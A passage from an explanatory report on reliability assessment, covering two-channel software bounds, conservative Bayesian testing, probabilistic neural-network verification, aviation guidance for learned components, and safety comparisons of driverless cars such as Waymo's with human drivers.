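A's probability of failing on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand, so A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about it. The failure rates of two ordinary programs cannot be multiplied this way, because a demand on which one fails is probably difficult, and the other is then more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case for an imperfect B, in which it fails whenever A does.

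The formula treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor can only estimate them. One mistake could also ruin both channels, for instance if the engineers misunderstood when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a third number, *C*, and assume that a shared fault makes the system certain to fail:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P_A* × *P_B*,

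where *P_A* and *P_B* are the assessor's estimates when there is no shared fault. With one in 1,000 for each channel and one in 100,000 for *C*, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000.

Testing can support the figure for A, but the figure for B comes from judgement. Littlewood and Rushby divide most of B's figure between errors in the formal specification and gaps the proof leaves between the specification and the running code. They allow another one in 10,000 for errors in the proof software. The value of *C* follows British practice, in which assessors seldom accept a claim below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system.

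If both channels became ten times as good, the product would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million, but the total would stay at about one in 100,000 because *C* would not change. Two channels can turn two modest claims into a stronger one, but they cannot reach aviation's target unless somebody can show that shared mistakes are equally rare. Littlewood and Rushby themselves suggest that this may be a reason to distrust claims of ultra-high reliability.

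A second channel can also act when it should not, and designers have to count these failures too. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, and an unnecessary emergency stop by the shuttle could cause a rear-end collision.

### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Bayesian methods let assessors combine test results with what they believed beforehand, but someone with optimistic beliefs can get an optimistic answer. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that expert judgement will continue to play a part, because nobody can make a claim about safety with certainty. In a conservative calculation, the expert states only a limited belief, and the assessor assumes the worst about everything else. The 5.1% for the warehouse robot was calculated this way, without any further testing.

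Clean testing greatly improves such a bound. Suppose that an expert believes with probability θ (theta) that a program is perfect, and has no opinion about how often it would fail otherwise. After *n* clean hours, the probability of a failure in the next hour is below

(1 − θ) / (θ × e × *n*), where e ≈ 2.718.

After *n* hours of testing without failure, the worst case is an imperfect program that fails about once in *n* hours. One that failed much more often would probably have failed already, and one that fails much less often is unlikely to fail in the next hour. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the program is perfect. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour below one in a billion, the tester needs 41 million failure-free hours if θ is 90%, 3.7 million if it is 99%, and 370,000 if it is 99.9%.

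These figures are far below the three billion hours the zero-failure rule requires. The claims differ slightly, because the rule bounds the failure rate with 95% confidence, whereas this method gives a single probability that includes the expert's doubt. The reduction comes almost entirely from θ. A fleet of aircraft could collect 3.7 million hours fairly quickly, but somebody would first have to justify 99% confidence that a complex program contains no fault that could cause a failure.

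A self-driving car cannot prevent every death, because other drivers can cause some that it cannot avoid. But an expert can state how likely it is that the car's death rate is low. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that the car causes at most one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the American rate. After ten million miles without a death, the expected rate is at most about half the human rate, even under the worst assumption about the remaining 10%. If the expert is only 50% sure beforehand, the expected rate after the same test could be as high as about 29 deaths per billion miles, more than two and a half times the human rate. The road test needs far fewer than 275 million miles in the first case, but only because the expert had evidence before the test began.

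Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian methods to driverless cars, starting with the questions in the RAND study. They found that prior knowledge could help substantially if the design gave engineers strong reasons to expect safety before road testing, but that some targets remained too strict to verify in practice. They also warned against treating a decline in how often human drivers take over from a car as evidence of its safety, and showed that some estimates meant to be cautious are too optimistic.

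### What evidence would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement between Daniels and Tudor and their critics concerns facts that nobody has collected. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They also found that users of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, did not agree on what failure rate its recommended practices achieve. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such information secret.

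In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini say that defenders of DO-178C would need evidence that most systems developed under it have met the one in a billion bound, and that following the guidance was the reason. Defenders could then estimate the probability that the guidance will work for the next aircraft. Even a rough estimate would be useful, because assessors could combine it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini expect that without test results, the probability of catastrophe over the life of an aircraft type would still be too high.

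Under the zero-failure rule, researchers would need 299 randomly chosen programs, all of which had met their target, to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of certified programs meet theirs. Showing that a single program had met its target would take billions of flying hours. Aircraft contain many programs, so finding 299 is possible, but few programs will ever accumulate that many hours.

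Perfection is somewhat easier to investigate, because a single failure disproves it. Supporting Littlewood and Rushby's figure of one in 1,000 for the simple channel would take about 3,000 formally verified programs of similar difficulty with no known failure after long use, and a figure of one in 100 would take about 300. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, so proofs alone do not justify such figures, though those systems were much more complex than a reactor's backup. A public register of verified programs, their assumptions and their later failures would give assessors a better basis for choosing θ or *p_B* than their own confidence in the method.

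## Whether a probabilistic guarantee for a learned component can be trusted

An assessor may reasonably hope that a short, formally verified program is perfect, but not that a neural network that finds cars in camera images is, because such networks make mistakes even in their developers' own tests. Anyone who uses one has to accept some probability of failure, and the assessor has to find out how large it is. The two main ways to do this are to calculate the probability from the network's internal structure and to estimate it from random trials.

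### Why worst-case checks fit neural networks badly

A worst-case check fails a whole region if any input in it produces a bad output. As Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, such a check treats all violations alike. A region of images fails whether the network errs on one in a trillion or on a third of them. That is the right standard for a kernel that attackers will probe, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about how often a camera network errs in ordinary traffic.

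Worst-case tools also fail to prove some true properties. To avoid checking every combination of units, most of them calculate a range for each unit's value and pass the ranges from layer to layer. The ranges come out too wide because the calculation ignores that the units all depend on the same inputs. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli give the example of a toy network with two inputs and four hidden units, whose output lies between −33 and about 19. Simple ranges put it between −56 and 32. If the output had to stay above −40, the network would meet the requirement, but this check could not prove it.

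### The question in terms of probability

The alternative is to choose a probability distribution over inputs, draw an input X from it, and ask whether

P(the network's output for X is bad) ≤ ε.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, an input on which a network fails matters only in proportion to its probability. If all such inputs have a combined probability of one in a million, the network easily meets a bound of one in 1,000.

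The guarantee depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. Researchers usually pick a convenient one, such as normally distributed noise around a single input or a uniform distribution over a region. Neither describes what a shuttle bus encounters on its route, so even a correct proof may not bound the probability of failure there.

### Adding up probability piece by piece

Branch and bound is a method that divides a hard problem into easier parts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use it as follows:

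1. Mark the whole input region as undecided.
2. Take the undecided piece with the highest probability and divide it.
3. Calculate the range of outputs for each new piece. If every output in the range is acceptable, the piece is safe. If every output is bad, it is unsafe. Otherwise it stays undecided.
4. Add up the probabilities of the safe pieces and of the unsafe pieces, and repeat until little remains undecided.

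The failure probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe pieces and at most one minus the total probability of the safe pieces. To choose where to divide the inputs, Li and colleagues run the network on random inputs and cut close to the boundary between good and bad outputs, which leaves large pieces entirely on one side.

They tested nine of the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, on a property that forbids the advice "clear of conflict". The inputs were normally distributed. Four of the results were:

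| Network | Failure probability is at least | Failure probability is at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% | 1.5% | 47 seconds |
| 5-3 | 0% | 2.7% | 81 seconds |
| 3-1 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 190 seconds |
| 3-7 | 0.011% | 7.6% | 386 seconds |

The calculation proves that network 3-7 meets a bound of 10% and misses a bound of one in 10,000, but it does not settle whether the network meets a bound of 1%. A simpler version of branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a piece, had not finished on any of the nine networks after two hours.

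The method did worse on networks with nine inputs and 100 hidden units that control a simulated rocket landing. It stopped within 34 seconds, but left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided, depending on the network and the property. Li and colleagues let the program stop once every undecided piece was small, but many small pieces can add up to a large share of the probability. They acknowledge that in the worst case the computation still grows very fast with the number of inputs.

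*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) divides the problem by hidden unit instead. It considers the on and off cases of a ReLU unit separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the calculated ranges become narrower. Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks the procedure always reaches the right answer in finite time, though it may take too long to be practical.

In their main tests, they added a little random noise to a picture that the network labels correctly and asked whether the network would still get it right with a probability of at least 95%. Each question had a limit of 120 seconds. On handwritten digits, the better version of their method decided every question for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, taking a quarter of a second on average, and 57% for one with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. On small colour photographs, it decided every question for a network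 with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, but only a third for a convolutional network (the usual type for images) with four layers. Their method splits units, which suits networks with many inputs. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, an older method that splits the input region decided 92% of the questions and theirs decided 48%.

These are respectable sizes, but the claims are modest, since the bound is 5% and concerns only noise around one picture. Wang and Tsiotras found it too slow to calculate the probability of each piece exactly, so they estimated it by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all the problems. The results they report are therefore statistical, although their theorem is exact.

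### Counting failures in random trials

A tester can also ignore the network's structure, run the system on *N* random inputs and count the failures. Suppose that there are *k*. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the condition under which the tester may claim a failure probability of at most ε:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N*−*i*) ≤ β.

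C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. The left side is the probability that a system with a failure rate of exactly ε would show *k* failures or fewer. If that probability is at most β, the tester can make the claim with confidence 1 − β. β is therefore the chance of a misleading sample, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains.

With no failures, only the first term remains, which gives the exact form of the zero-failure rule:

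(1 − ε)^*N* ≤ β, or *N* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For an ε of 0.001 and a β of one in a million, the tester needs ln β / ln(1 − ε) = −13.816 / −0.0010005 ≈ 13,809 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 16,700 runs in total.

The warehouse robot needed 2,995 tasks without a failure for the same ε at 95% confidence. With 4.6 times as many runs, a misleading sample becomes 50,000 times less likely. Lowering ε by the same factor takes far more runs, so sampling can make a bound of one in 1,000 nearly certain but is impractical for a bound of one in a billion.

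The number of runs required does not depend on the size of the network. A network with a billion parameters needs 13,809 runs, the same as one with a hundred, so sampling works for systems that no branch-and-bound tool can handle.

However, the runs must be new. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses the zero-failure formula to find regions in which a network gives a desired output. The program proposes boxes in which every example so far was good. Some boxes pass only by luck, especially those with few examples, so the program draws new points from each box that has too few examples and discards the box if any point fails.

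A designer who also uses the sample to choose the design needs more data. For problems with *d* adjustable quantities, *From Global to Local* (2026) gives (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*) as a sufficient number of runs. With ten such quantities, an ε of 0.001 and a β of one in a million, that is about 47,600 runs. The formula holds only for convex problems, in which every local optimum is global, so it does not cover training a neural network. The safe course is to test a network on data not used to train it.

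Wang, Cohen and colleagues applied the binomial condition to learned controllers for a simulated model racing car. They started the car in a million random states, ran each simulation for two seconds, and chose an ε of 1% and a β of one in ten billion. With these values, the condition allows about 9,400 unsafe runs in a million. The region they could certify as safe covered 21% to 51% of the drivable states, depending on how they had trained the controller.

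### When service differs from the tests

Suppose that the shuttle's camera network finds the car in all 13,809 test images. The network never misses a car in clear weather, but in fog it misses one in ten on average. Fog appears in one test image in 1,000, so the network's true miss rate under test conditions is one in 10,000, and it had a 25% chance of finding every car. In winter, fog appears in one image in 20, and the same network misses one car in 200, which is five times the bound of one in 1,000.

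A distributionally robust bound holds for every distribution close to the tested one. Two simple versions start from ε, the bound for the tested distribution, which is 0.1% here. If no kind of input becomes more than *c* times as common in service, the failure probability is at most *c*ε. Fog has become 50 times as common, so this version gives 5%, which is valid but ten times the actual failure probability. If instead no event's probability changes by more than δ (delta), the failure probability is at most ε + δ. With a δ of 1%, the bound is 1.1%, and running 100 times as many tests would lower it only to 1.001%.

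After a certain point, more tests of the same kind waste money, and the developer should find out how far service will differ from the tests. Neither formula gives *c* or δ. If it snows in service but never snowed in the tests, no finite *c* is large enough.

Another reply is to measure how narrowly each run succeeds. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) scores each run of a whole system by how far its path could shift before it broke the requirement, then estimates how low the worst scores are. If only 1% of a car's runs have a margin below 20 centimetres, any change in conditions that moves every path by less than 20 centimetres causes at most 1% of the runs to fail. The paper uses these scores to compare four neural networks that keep a car in its lane in a driving simulator. Such margins protect against gusts and worn tyres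 better than against a camera that stops seeing the lane, because losing sight of the lane can move the car by any distance.

Designers can also monitor the system in service. A monitor that counts misses is slow to detect the effect of fog, since the first miss comes after 200 images on average, and something other than the camera has to notice it. Measuring visibility allows an immediate reaction, but only to changes the designers thought of. The shuttle then needs a safe response. If it stops whenever the fog is thick, every shuttle in the city stops on the same morning, much as Waymo's taxis did when the traffic lights failed.

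### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. If a network fails on one input in a million, 13,809 random tests have a 98.6% chance of missing the fault, but an attacker who can study the network may find it in minutes by repeatedly changing an input in the direction that makes the output worse. The term *c* in the bound above is then practically unlimited, because the attacker can use the failing input repeatedly.

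One answer is to keep the worst-case proof for the part of the system whose failure would hurt somebody. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe a "safety filter" which, like the safety layers based on RSS, overrides an unverified controller when necessary. In one version, the filter calculates every position the car could reach, under any disturbance up to a fixed size, if it took the proposed action and then handed over to a fallback controller. It allows the action only if none of those positions is a collision. An attacker who can only cause disturbances up to that size therefore cannot cause a crash within the period the filter looks ahead.

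The proof needs an accurate model of how the car moves, which engineers can usually supply. It also needs the true positions of the car and everything around it. If a sticker on a van makes the van invisible to the camera, the filter works correctly but on false information. Worst-case proofs for cameras still cover only small changes to particular pictures.

In their 2025 paper, Marzari and colleagues try to cover larger changes by estimating the range of each hidden unit from random samples and using the estimates in an ordinary worst-case calculation. With at least 99% confidence, they could certify changes to a picture up to 3.6 times as large as purely worst-case tools could. Simple sampling theory shows how often new inputs will fall outside an estimated range, but not by how much, so they add results from the statistics of extreme values. These results depend on assumptions about how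 the outputs behave near their limits. A narrow spike that no sample came near could violate those assumptions, and an attacker would look for such a spike.

### From parts to a whole

If an engineer has a separate bound on each component's probability of failure, the sum of the bounds is a safe limit for the whole system, as it is for the steps of a long-running system, but it grows quickly. If the shuttle's camera takes ten images a second during a five-second turn, and the network has up to a one in 1,000 chance of misreading each one, the sum for the turn is 5%. Missing a car in one image seldom matters if the network finds it in the next, but the bound for single images does not show how often the network misses a car in several images in a row.

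Each component also changes the inputs the others receive. If the controller steers a little too far left, the camera sees the road from an angle that was rare in its tests. Its lane estimate is then wrong, and the controller steers further left. A bound for the camera on its own test images does not cover this feedback. A similar problem arises over time. The certificate for the racing car covers two seconds from a random starting state, but the state the car ends in is not random in the same way, so multiplying the result does not give a guarantee for a whole race.

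Wang, Cohen and colleagues provide some evidence of how large these effects are. In a simpler simulation, they could calculate exactly from which states a car can stay on the track. They ran the same kind of safety filter with this exact answer and with several approximations, for 100 trials each. With the exact answer, the car never crashed. One hand-designed approximation wrongly classed unsafe states as safe at a rate of only 2.35%, but the car crashed in 27% of the trials. The team suspects errors from a smoothing step needed to use the approximation in the filter. Another design combined several conditions that were each sound but that the car was not guaranteed to be able to satisfy together, and the car crashed in 14% of the trials.

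The learned approximations did much better, with no crashes in at least 99% of the trials. This is encouraging but far from a certificate, because they had been fitted to that track, and even 100 trials without a crash would only support a crash rate below about 3% at 95% confidence.

Engineers can instead test the whole system, as the race-car team and Lindemann and colleagues do. The binomial condition works for complete journeys as well as for single images, and testing complete journeys covers all the interactions. But the engineers have to repeat the tests whenever they change a component, and they can run millions of journeys only in a simulator, which differs from the road and so introduces another change of distribution.

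Engineers can sometimes combine separate guarantees by leaving a margin between them. In the model-car study, one filter planned with a simplified model and relied on a second controller to follow the plan. The combination is provably safe if the second controller corrects errors faster than the plan approaches the edge of the safe region, but the team could not work out the controller's speed. With the standard setting, the car stayed safe in 98% of the trials. When the team shrank the safe region slightly, the car stayed safe in every trial and covered almost the same distance. But they found this margin by trial and error, and a margin that works on one track may be too small on another.

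### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities have responded cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks whose training ends before approval. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will work, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep test data separate from training data. They must also quantify how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data, and plan to record data in service so that the safety assessment can continue. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes networks that stay fixed after approval from those that keep learning.

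These requirements address the distribution much more than ε. The European guidance sets no separate failure bound for learned components, so the usual bounds for aircraft functions still apply. The agency said that, for the time being, it did not expect to accept learned components at the two strictest development levels, which are used for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

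A simple calculation supports this restriction. A camera network that processes ten images a second and misreads one in 1,000 makes 36 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in 1,000 had a "major" effect, such effects would occur 3,600 times as often as aviation allows. The limit for major effects is roughly one per 100,000 hours, the loosest of aviation's three limits for serious failures.

A network with a failure bound of one in 1,000 can still be useful if something else protects the aircraft when the network fails. Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning about two channels applies to this case. If the network fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor puts the probability that a simple, proven safety filter is imperfect at one in 1,000, the two fail together on at most one demand in a million, apart from any mistake they share. If the filter uses the same camera as the network, they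 share the most likely mistake, and the two probabilities can no longer be multiplied.

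## What counts as safe enough: the example of driverless vehicles

Cars have never had a failure bound like aviation's one in a billion, because drivers cause most crashes and no authority certifies drivers to a failure rate. A regulator judging a driverless car can compare it with human drivers, but must then decide which drivers to use for the comparison.

### Four criteria and one taxi

Regulators have four main criteria to choose from. The first is a fixed limit on deaths per hour or per mile. The second and third compare the car with a human driver, either an average one or a competent and careful one. The fourth is whether fewer people will die on the roads once the car is in use.

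In an example with invented figures, average drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, careful drivers cause 0.5, and a driverless taxi causes 0.7. The fixed limit is one death per ten million hours, or one per 300 million miles at 30 miles per hour.

| Criterion | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles | Verdict on the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed figure | 0.33 | Fail |
| Competent and careful driver | 0.5 | Fail |
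| Average driver | 1.0 | Pass |
| Fewer deaths overall, night service | 1.8 | Pass |
| Fewer deaths overall, day service | 0.3 | Fail |

Whether the taxi meets the last criterion depends on which journeys it replaces. Suppose that 40 of every 100 million miles are empty runs between passengers. At night, the other 60 million replace trips by drivers going home from bars, who cause three deaths per 100 million miles, so the service prevents 1.8 deaths and causes 0.7. By day, half of the 60 million replace trips by average drivers and half replace bus journeys. The buses run anyway, so the service prevents only 0.3 deaths and still causes 0.7.

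A taxi that caused 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would be more dangerous than the average driver but would still save lives at night. One that caused 0.2 would meet every criterion in the table. The choice of criterion therefore matters most for a car that is only somewhat safer than human drivers.

### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the two main requirements are that the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk and that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

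The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, countries that have signed the agreement behind the global regulation are expected to start adopting some or all of it into law, or to explain in writing why they can't.

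Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, though journalists in the summer expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

Neither version depends on a stated failure bound. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the texts set no single clear-cut metric and emphasize a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes reproduced in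 GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

This approach lets the manufacturer choose the numbers. A safety case must include a criterion for how much risk is acceptable, and the approving authority judges whether that criterion is good enough. Waymo already works this way. It groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each group and checks every new software release against them, but its public account of the process gives no figures.

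Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft UN regulation also addresses unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal for interpreting it. Under the proposal, a car may slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others must adjust their speed. The shuttle could therefore wait for a gap without breaking the rule. A shuttle that never turned would presumably break it, but "unreasonable" does not specify a time limit, so someone would still have to set a deadline for the verifier to check.

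The European Union has come closest to setting a figure. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of automated driving systems, mentions one death per ten million hours of operation, based on European accident data, as an indicative criterion that "could be considered" when a system enters the market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

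Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the four criteria. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. A car could meet the first aim and work against the second if it mostly carried people who would otherwise take the bus. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

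### What the crash records show

Legal standards mostly refer to careful drivers, but crash statistics describe average ones. Waymo explains that calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that state, which nobody records. Waymo uses such an ideal driver as a benchmark when it examines how its cars avoid collisions, but its published crash comparisons use all drivers in the same areas.

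The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit backed by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, compared federal reports of driverless-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police records of human crashes. Companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The team therefore read 736 crash accounts and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in 22% of them.

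Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%, but it accounts only for chance variation in the 64 crashes. The judgements about what a reasonable person would report add further error.

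*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It was written by Waymo researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives the counts implied by Waymo's published percentages. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

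| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The gains differ between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and usually another driver hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

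### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo's benchmark includes two adjustments that Teoh and colleagues did not make. It adds unreported injury crashes, which federal estimates put at 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

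The second adjustment may partly explain why estimates for San Francisco differ so widely. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate only 35% below that of human drivers. The figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so both could be right. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, though from few miles of driving.

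Using better drivers as the benchmark for driverless vehicles has so far changed the results little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars, which have more safety technology.

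Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injuries, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. In a single-author preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a federal question about seat belts to identify empty cars, and found no passengers in just over half of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the share of these driverless crashes that injured someone rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

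Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer about how well the cars drive, but empty miles still matter for total harm because they add risk without transporting anyone. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty (an invented figure), its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be 70% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

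All these rates are for Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage for a comparison. American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can include every operator. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, like those the shuttle risks at its junction, made up a share of driverless crashes less than half their share of human ones. But a language model classified the crashes from the companies' own descriptions, and the finding is less secure when Jang adjusts the human data to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate. Comparing crash types also can't show whether any company's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

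The same IIHS study drew opposite reactions. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both can be right, because the first view concerns how safe roads should be, while Adkins is discussing how safe driverless cars should have to be.

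Whether Waymo's cars are compared with the average driver or a careful one may no longer matter much. By Waymo's figures, a careful driver would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes to do better than its cars. That seems unlikely, because other people run into careful drivers too. The comparison would be much closer for a company whose cars were 20% safer than average, and that company might not publish the mileage needed to make it.

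### Injuries are not yet evidence about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the driverless record up to 2024. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

Waymo's fleet has now covered almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for a test with no deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have a 20% chance of causing at most one death over that distance, so a single fatal crash would leave it unclear whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the national one. If Waymo's true rate were a fifth of the national rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. If it were half the national rate, Waymo would need nearly two billion miles for an 80% chance. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first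 half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027 and nearly two billion in 2034.

The national rate is also a poor match because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8% for human drivers. Low-speed crashes are seldom fatal, so an 82% fall in injury crashes there does not establish an 82% fall in deaths.

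Waymo offers indirect evidence. Alcohol cannot impair its software, and the company designs its cars to obey speed limits, which removes some leading causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes all began with human mistakes, so the test could not include a crash that only a machine would cause, such as when a car from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

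### Whether to release a slightly safer car now

Some people would release driverless cars as soon as they are a little safer than human drivers. In a RAND model that Waymo cites, this policy prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer car.

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars could take over a fifth of the driving. Today's car is 10% safer than the average driver and would save 20 lives a year. In ten years, a better car will be 80% safer and save 160 a year. Releasing today's car instead of waiting for the better one would save 200 lives over the decade, even if the early release doesn't speed up development. If experience on the road helps engineers improve the software, the gain is larger.

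If driverless cars replaced human drivers, crashes would still kill 180 people a year, and some of those people would have lived if humans had kept driving. A car that is 10% safer overall might kill more pedestrians while protecting its passengers better. Under Hansson's test, the operator would have to show that each group gains. Waymo can make a fair attempt, since its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have each fallen by more than 80%, but a newcomer with little mileage could not.

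Driverless vehicles also shift responsibility from drivers to companies. A drunk driver who kills somebody is to blame, but a company that releases software it knows to be only slightly safer than human drivers has chosen in advance to accept some deaths while earning fares. A single fault may also recur in every car it runs. This objection supports strict liability and a duty to keep improving the software. It is a weaker reason to delay release, because drunk drivers would stay on the road in the meantime.

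Public trust could change the calculation more than either objection. Suppose early deaths provoked a ban that also kept the better car off the road. Each year of the ban would cause 160 more deaths, so a 15-month ban would cancel the decade's gain. A five-year ban would cause 800 more deaths, so early release would be the worse policy if it raised the chance of such a ban by more than 25 percentage points.

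The evidence on trust is thin and mixed. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes of the companies involved, Uber and Cruise. Uber's crash, in 2018, killed a pedestrian. But Waymo kept expanding, and Jacobs reports that it operates in 11 American cities. So far, crashes have mainly hurt the companies involved in them.

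Better data could narrow the dispute. If every operator had to publish its miles, with and without passengers, regulators could see whether newcomers match Waymo. Whether a moderately safer taxi saves lives depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled, which surveys could establish. Crash rates for successive software releases would show how fast the cars improve, but they would have to be compared with miles driven in simulation to tell whether driving on public roads causes the improvement. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would make each estimate less certain. The independent comparison depends on reading crash reports by hand, which Teoh and colleagues warn cannot keep up with growing fleets.

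## Whether advanced AI models should have a stated limit on the probability of catastrophe

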